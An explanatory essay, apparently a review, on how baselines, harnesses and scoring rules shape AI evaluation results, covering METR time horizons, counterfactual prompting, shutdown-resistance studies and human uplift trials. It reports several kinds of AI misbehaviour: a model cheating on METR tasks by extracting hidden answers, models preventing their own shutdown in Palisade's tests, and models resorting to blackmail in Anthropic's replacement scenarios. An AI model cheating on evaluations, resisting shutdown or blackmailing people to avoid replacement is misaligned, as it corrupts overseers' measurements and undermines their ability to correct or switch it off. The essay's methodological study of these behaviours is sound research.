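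The adjustment for errors in task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. The longest recorded times are probably too long, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. But doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

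Most of these estimates lie well inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But when METR applied the noise adjustment and used only private tasks, four curves gave estimates between 5.2 and 5.6 hours, close to the bottom of the interval. The interval comes from resampling tasks and attempts, so it reflects chance in which tasks METR included but not errors in their recorded lengths.

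### Whether the growth trend survives

The March study did not refit the growth trend, but its results suggest that the trend should be more robust than the individual horizons, because a 40% cut in a horizon is only 0.74 of a doubling. If horizons rise through six doublings in two years, they double every four months. Cutting the last estimate by 40% leaves 5.26 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. This calculation is crude, since the real trend line uses many models, but it shows the approximate size of the effect.

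*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies how METR treats human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons changed much more. An error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look easier than it was. Most of the corrections in METR's own study lower horizons instead.

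The doubling time is stable because a uniform error cancels out. If every recorded time is too long by a factor *c*, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and correcting the error shifts the line on a logarithmic chart down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional and make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. AI wrote practically all the reanalysis code, and the code is public, so other researchers can check it.

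The starting date has a larger effect than any of these variations. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. The last column below, calculated from the newer figures, shows each doubling time as growth over a year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
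| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over two years, these rates multiply the horizon by 13, 48 and 300, so the forecast depends largely on the starting date chosen. The figure for the whole period barely changes with the new tasks, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

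The new tasks made growth since 2023 look faster by lowering the estimates for old models and raising those for recent ones. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more have completion times measured from people doing them. The other times are estimated.

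A shorter doubling time since 2024 could mean that progress sped up, or that a few noisy recent estimates happen to be high. METR's own comparison of trend lines favoured exponential growth over linear and hyperbolic growth, but it used AI models released only up to March 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis of the newer data, found that four reasonable statistical models fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. This is a failure of identifiability that later data will eventually resolve.

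### Counting a cheated task

A score also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
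|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done had it not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be too harsh. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining ones are representative, but a model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Discarding also left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting cheating as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the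 tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to judge risk, but an estimate that relies on the trend is not new evidence for it.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

All these recalculations rely on the same limited set of long tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published new results on harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the new results put the horizons of recent models,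 including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between January's doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

The report also included work that a program cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend in horizons held after a change to longer tasks, but it does not measure how good models are at work where success is a matter of judgment.

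Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style estimates with models' success rates on companies' own research tasks. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, which he says is 33 and 41 times shorter than the METR-style figures.

That comparison changes the tasks, the people who judge success, and the human times all at once. The human times differ because METR's professionals come to each task with little context. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would account for most of OpenAI's gap, leaving a factor of about three. His METR-style figure is also an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, since METR had not measured these models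 on its original tasks. The comparison is good evidence against reading a horizon as the amount of real work a model can take over, but it cannot show which difference is responsible for the gap.

### The same model in different harnesses

METR tested the effect of the harness more cleanly in January, when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks.

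| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The heavy overlap between each pair's confidence intervals is a poor test of whether the harness matters, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both harnesses used the same tasks. METR compared each model's scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger shift in the other direction, but it was not significant. When METR ran three models on the new tasks in both harnesses, the horizons were nearly the same, and o3's difference had disappeared. Changing the harness had little effect on METR's conclusions.

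The choice of harness had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in another, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. The higher score came from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that this harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to a model as it works. The lower score came from a Standard harness that is the same for every company's models.

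The 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' scores in the Standard harness, though even a neutral harness may still happen to suit some models better than others. The 99.9% shows that Astra can solve almost everything in the benchmark when run with this software, so the 62.7% is not an upper limit on what it can do. The higher score is more relevant to customers who will use the same features, and to anyone worried about what the model could do for skilled users. Comparing it with a rival's Standard score would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the software.

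The 37-point gap also comes from a single model, so we can't use it to work out how much of the 99.9% to credit to the software in general. Testing an older model with an equally well-designed adapter would help. If the older model's score rose from 20% to 90%, the software would deserve most of the credit, but a rise from 20% to 30% would suggest that Astra had some ability it couldn't use with the Standard harness. Either way, ARC Prize's organisers do not regard a near-perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the benchmark's closed and predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

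### When a language model does the labelling

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance as angry or calm, and then run their statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) tested how often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

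About one hypothesis in three led to a wrong conclusion with the best models, and about half did with small models. The errors included false positives, missed effects, and effects with the wrong direction or size. Mahale could measure only how often circuit analyses disagreed, because nobody knows the true circuit. Here, human labels for the same texts provided a reference answer, although human labels contain mistakes too.

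More accurate models made fewer of these errors but did not eliminate them. An invented example shows why. Two political parties each publish 1,000 posts, and 30% of each party's posts are angry. A model recognises 90% of the angry posts from either party. It also mislabels 5% of the first party's calm posts as angry, and 15% of the second party's, perhaps because the second party uses more slang. The measured rates are then

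first party: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%

second party: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 37.5%

The model labels about 90% of the posts correctly overall, but its labels show a 7-point gap where none exists. With 1,000 posts in each group, that gap is statistically significant, and labelling more posts would make it more significant. A model that makes different errors might produce no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

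Baumann and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for small effects and results near the significance threshold. Human labels reduced false positives and helped researchers choose a model. Statistical corrections that adjust the final estimate for labelling errors were much less useful, because they mostly reduced false positives but missed more real effects. With a few models and a handful of reworded prompts, a researcher could easily and deliberately make almost any result look significant, so researchers need to settle on the model and prompt before anyone sees the results.

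## Reworded prompts and changed scenarios in behavioural tests

Social scientists who label texts with a language model hope that rewording the prompt won't change the labels. In counterfactual prompting, researchers edit a prompt to see whether a particular change affects the model's output. For instance, to find out whether a model treats men and women differently, they change "he" to "she" in a description of a patient and check whether the diagnosis changes. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and it looks like a controlled experiment in which only one factor differs.

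Changing a factor in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, also changes the wording. Models often change their answers after edits that keep the meaning the same, so some of the diagnoses that change after a gender swap would have changed after any edit of that size. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and either could affect the output.

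### The paraphrase baseline

To measure how much surface changes affect a model's answers, Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and left out those where the patient's gender was medically relevant. For each question, they made one version with the gender swapped and another in which a language model reworded one sentence. The table gives the answer flip rate (the share of questions on which the model changed its answer) for two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

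| Model | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The smaller model changed about 137 answers after the gender swap, but it also changed about 130 after a harmless paraphrase. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but there is stronger evidence that it responds to gender in particular. Someone who compared only the raw rates would wrongly conclude that the smaller model is the greater concern.

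The reworded prompt is a null baseline here because it shows how often answers change when the patient's gender stays the same.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, one model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. They therefore measured the fraction of tokens each targeted edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same fraction, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest one that did not change too much.

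Flip rates also discard information. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same although the edit clearly had an effect. Yang and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

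It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For each prompt *i* they compute

Δ*ᵢ* = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and use a paired t-test to check whether the average Δ is above zero. Suppose the paraphrase lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 only to 0.93. The divergence is then about 0.021 for the targeted edit and 0.001 for the paraphrase, so Δ is 0.020. Pairing the two edits on the same prompt helps because some prompts are close calls, where any change of wording has a large effect.

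### Checking the test itself

Yang and colleagues ran a positive control to check that a test with such a demanding baseline could still detect an effect. They swapped the gender terms in patient descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after paraphrasing, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 96%. For a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age instead. Four of the five measures showed no effect in the smaller model, and the fifth showed a marginal one (p = 0.046).

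The positive control shows only that the test can detect an overwhelming effect. To check whether it could detect smaller ones, Yang and colleagues added artificial effects of known size to the models' real outputs. Tests based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while those based on flip rates usually missed them. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false alarm about 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

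### Published tests of bias, run again

The MedPerturb benchmark paper reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues reran the analysis with paraphrases. The benchmark uses 100 patient descriptions and asks whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add hesitant language or add colourful language. Combining the four edits and three questions with two models and five measures gave 120 tests.

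Only 5 of the 120 were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all for colourful language in the smaller model. These five involve just two of the three questions, so they amount to about two findings. Neither gender edit had a detectable effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

Weaker baselines would have made the edits' effects look larger and more common. On the question about managing at home, colourful language caused 26 points more flips than adding a single irrelevant sentence to the prompt, and 17 points more than the matched paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with rerunning the unchanged prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded that random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase, though the two comparisons also used different statistics.

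The length matching worked for the gender edits, where 98% of paraphrases came within the tolerance, but often failed for the style edits. Some style edits changed so much of a description that GPT-5.2 could not paraphrase it to the same extent without altering its meaning. The baseline paraphrases for colourful language therefore sometimes changed the text too little, which makes the one positive result less certain. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since half of those paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target.

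A real bias can pass the test. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from a collection called Bias in Bios and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. They then fitted

change in log-odds of "professor" = β × *d* + error

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by that of "nurse", and *d* is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. In both models β was about −0.5. For a biography at even odds, a swap to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few biographies were anywhere near even odds, so the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than with paraphrasing. Someone who looked at flip rates alone would have called the model practically unbiased.

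This result exposes a weakness in some of the null results, which rely on flip rates and divergences. These measure how far an output moves, but not in which direction. Suppose that changing a patient's gender to female always lowers the log-odds of a clinic visit by 0.5, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.5 half the time and lowers them by 0.5 otherwise. Both edits move the output about equally far, so a test that ignores direction finds no difference between them, even though only the first reveals a bias. Yang and colleagues used such tests on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people of varying gender, race and age. Changing the person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic contrasts differed significantly from paraphrasing. A test that accounted for direction might have given a different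 result.

Yang and colleagues take their null results to mean that they could not distinguish the effects from those of paraphrasing, not that no bias exists. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, especially in medical text, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The medical data sets were also small, and the more sensitive measures need answer probabilities, which are not available for closed models such as Claude.

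### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to harmless paraphrases of a prompt by scoring answers badly. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options, or search its output for a particular format. If a paraphrase leads the model to word the right answer differently, the scoring software may mark it wrong.

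Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Rankings can also be stable without a language-model judge, as they were on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules recognise equivalent expressions, where both methods did equally well.

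These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a reworded prompt turns 7 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 7 from wrong to right, accuracy does not change. In a sample of answers that people checked for Hua and colleagues, the 12 templates' answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. Anyone comparing average scores can ignore these changes, but they matter to a researcher who wants to know whether swapping a patient's gender altered the diagnosis.

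Yang and colleagues use answer probabilities, which resemble one of the scoring methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. However, Yang and colleagues score the targeted edit and the paraphrase the same way, so an overly sensitive score adds noise to both. This noise is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

### Shutdown resistance

Researchers also change scenarios to test claims about motives, where several explanations may fit the same behaviour. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the US organisation Palisade Research, reported that some models prevented their own shutdown. The researchers gave each model a series of simple maths problems and told it partway through that the computer would shut down before it could finish. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and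 Claude 4 Opus never did.

Some commenters suggested that the models had received conflicting instructions, since a model that shuts down cannot finish its task. Palisade responded with clearer prompts. Soon afterwards, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, built a similar test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They tested mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version, and did 500 runs for each of two OpenAI models. The changes to the scenario are relevant to different claims.

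| Change to the scenario | Claim it bears on | Palisade | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Models resist a shutdown that interrupts a task | o3 prevented it in 79% of runs | Gemini complied in 7% |
| An instruction to allow the shutdown | They do so against a direct instruction | Three OpenAI models still prevented it in some runs | Gemini complied in 84% |
| A statement that shutdown comes before the task | They do so even when the priority is clear | codex-mini prevented it in 47% of runs with one wording | Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied in 100% |
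| A threat to the model's existence | They act to preserve themselves | Resistance rose in every model tested | All three complied in 100% |
| Shutdown after the task is finished | They resist even with no task left to protect | – | All three complied in 100% |

The two columns are not comparable. Palisade counted only runs in which the model prevented the shutdown, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only explored its environment first. This helps explain why Gemini complied with the instruction to allow shutdown in every run at Palisade but in only 84% at DeepMind. Palisade's own rows are not fully comparable either, because Palisade changed other details between its early and later experiments, including where the instruction appeared, and some of these changes increased resistance.

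The last row is the most direct test of a survival drive. A model that resisted shutdown to survive should still resist after finishing its task, whereas one that resisted to finish the task would have no reason to. All three models complied. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion about the task. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. With the instruction to allow shutdown, failures were rarer, but the same possibility appeared in 89% of them.

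The DeepMind prompt that raised Gemini's compliance from 84% to 100% changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority over the task, and it told the model which command to use to comply, because Gemini had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Testing each change separately would show how much of the improvement came from the clearer priority.

The existential threats gave conflicting results, perhaps because the teams added them to different prompts. Palisade warned models that they would "never run again" without first clarifying which instruction took priority, and resistance rose. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models that they would be wiped and replaced, but used the clarified instructions, under which no model had resisted even without the threat. Their test could therefore detect only a preference strong enough to override a clear instruction. Palisade's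 test could detect a weaker preference, but it lacked a null baseline, so any alarming sentence might have had the same effect. Palisade could have checked this by warning instead that the computer held the only copy of somebody's thesis. Schlatter and colleagues also think the models probably recognised the threat as fictional.

Wording mattered even among the clear prompts. In their own test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance less than the wording they had written. One reader of Palisade's post described the task as a scoring rule, in which the model earned points for solving problems until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never prevented the shutdown and codex-mini did so once. With the "never run again" warning added, no model prevented it in more than 2 of 100 runs. The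 reader had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so their low rates are less surprising than o3's.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later, larger Palisade study of 13 models. Without an instruction to comply, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, and to 2% when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Instructions could therefore nearly eliminate resistance in all three models, but a user who did not foresee the conflict would not have given them.

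These experiments give little support to the report by TRT World (2025), relaying the Guardian's coverage, that AI models "may be developing" a survival drive. They do support the claim that some models will prevent a shutdown to complete a task, and the models Palisade tested often gave completing the task as their reason. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this as a safety concern, but regard it as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions rather than evidence that models pursue goals of their own. They do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

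One commenter on their post thought this distinction mattered less than they did. The commenter argued that a model can be dangerous without valuing survival, as long as it works out that staying switched on helps with its task. Obedience to a clear instruction would then show only that the instruction outweighed this reasoning. One author replied that if developers can set a model's goals and limits in plain language, they can simply tell it that shutdown comes first. The commenter doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance. Researchers could settle this disagreement with tests that combine a general instruction with a new shortcut, but not with tests where they add the relevant instruction.

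Another commenter pointed to a scenario where the behaviour persisted without the conflict. In Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment", models learned from fictional emails that they faced replacement and that an executive was having an affair. Most still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would share their goals. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup. The DeepMind result therefore explains the maths test better than shutdown resistance in general.

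Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that results from one harmless task are poor evidence that they would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

### Anecdotes and controls in research on scheming

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader criticism of research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research with 1970s attempts to find out whether apes could master language. They say the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge researchers studying scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

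Researchers can use control conditions to avoid relying on anecdotes. Suppose a chimpanzee signs "water" and then "bird" beside a swan. Before crediting it with a new phrase, we would need to know how often it makes those two signs in a row when there is no swan. Similarly, a transcript of a model deceiving its user is weak evidence that the deception is strategic unless we know how often the model makes the same false statements when deception would gain it nothing.

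This criticism applies more to some claims than to others. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, and that may be sufficient reason for a safety engineer to act. A claim about how often or why the model behaves that way needs a comparison. The shutdown studies largely meet this requirement, since they report rates over many runs and vary the scenario. But a high rate in one scenario means less if the researchers tried fifty others first, so they should also report how many scenarios they tried.

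### Unrelated questions under the same injection

Researchers also need a comparison when they ask a model about its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, describes experiments in which researchers injected a concept, such as text in capital letters, by steering the model towards it, and asked whether the model noticed. Control trials used the same question without an injection.

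In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are reported to have detected about 20% of the injected concepts and made almost no false claims on control trials. In one example, Opus 4.1 reported the injection immediately, which matters because a model that had already written several odd sentences about capital letters could have inferred the injection from them. Other parts of the answer, such as the remark that the thought felt "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question, according to Anthropic's paper.

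The control trials show that the model doesn't always claim to notice something, but an injection might still make it more likely to say "yes" to any question. The injected concept could then appear in the rest of the answer because steering makes a model write about that concept. Steering with a random direction would test whether the effect depends on the concept, but checking for a general push towards "yes" requires asking a different question under the same injection.

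Victor Godet, an independent critic of the result, asked the open model Mistral-22B questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" while injecting concepts. The injection pushed the model towards "yes" there too, although the question has nothing to do with introspection. To separate the two effects, let L be the log-odds of "yes" over "no". Then

specific effect = (change in L on the injection question) − (change in L on the unrelated question)

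In an invented example, an injection raises L, the log-odds of "yes", from −4 to 1 on the question about injected thoughts and from −9 to −4 on the sum. The probability of "yes" rises from 2% to 73% on the first question, but only from 0.01% to 2% on the second. L rises by 5 on both questions, so the specific effect is zero, even though the answers alone suggest that the model detects the injection and remains sensible about arithmetic. Researchers should therefore choose an unrelated question on which the model is similarly confident, or compare log-odds instead of answers.

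A push towards "yes" does not explain every result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that Godet later found above-chance detection on a task without a yes-or-no answer. For instance, if a model has to pick which of ten sentences carried the injection, a tendency to agree would not help, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The paper also describes a replication in a Qwen model, where the shift towards "yes" depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether a steered model might notice an anomaly because the text it is reading seems unlikely in its altered state. Such a model would detect that something was wrong without observing the injected concept, and only its ability to name the concept could distinguish this from observing the concept directly.

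## People, groups without AI and altered tasks as comparison points

The success rate of people using an AI system also needs a baseline. If 60% of them complete a task, the system may have helped a great deal, made no difference or hurt their performance, depending on whether 20%, 60% or 80% would have completed it without AI. Researchers can estimate the rate without AI by randomly assigning people to work with or without it.

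### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models have outscored experts on written biology tests, raising concerns that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

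Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The rate ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the group without AI finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

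After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Threefold uplift on a typical task is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial does not rule out a doubling or show that AI made no difference. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, although these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

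The trial also covered only part of what a real attempt would involve. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The benefit might be larger with newer models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, so AI would probably have looked more useful beside a group with no internet access.

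Participants' opinions about whether AI helped would have been a poor substitute for comparing the two groups. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Experienced software developers

The gap between opinion and measurement was larger in a trial by METR, whose time horizons appeared earlier. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip then decided, for nearly all of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The measure was

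change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

| Source of the estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Randomised comparison | +19% |

AI made the developers about a fifth slower, though they believed it had saved them a fifth of their time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The estimate was 34% before Becker and colleagues corrected for task difficulty, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

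Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose when to use AI. If a developer used it mainly for quick jobs, her AI tasks would take less time even if AI didn't help. The researchers also defined the tasks in advance, whereas several earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can increase without more work getting done.

Developers could choose not to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so one who knew when it would save time could have used it only then and been no slower. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown, though some developers may have accepted slower work because it took less effort. They also caution that these developers averaged five years' experience with large, mature projects. AI might help much more on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

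METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported that the direction of the effect had changed. For ten developers from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but it appears to misread the sign of METR's reported "speedup of -18%", which means 18% less time.

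METR considers the new figures very weak evidence of how large the speedup is, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, reducing the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25%. If she enters only the other five tasks in the trial, it will correctly measure a saving of zero on those tasks, but random assignment cannot correct for the tasks she left out.

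The original trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. The slowdown may therefore have been smaller across all his work than on the tasks he submitted.

Other problems arose after assignment. One developer in the second study finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI.

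Every alternative has drawbacks. METR could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but these would be less like the developers' real work. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even fewer enthusiasts would join. Surveys are cheap, and METR (2026) considers them a useful complement to trials, but the first trial showed that people answer complex quantitative questions badly. Company records cover far more people. In data on 22,000 developers that *Vibe Coding* cites, gains for individuals persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. But such records cannot show how much of either change AI caused without a comparable group that did not use it.

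### Comparing a model with people

People can also serve as a comparison for a model working alone. The result of this human baseline depends on who takes the test, how hard they try, what tools they use and how much time they have. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should therefore state how many people took part, what qualified them, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and model versions of the test. Those without a human baseline should explain why they have none and give another reference point.

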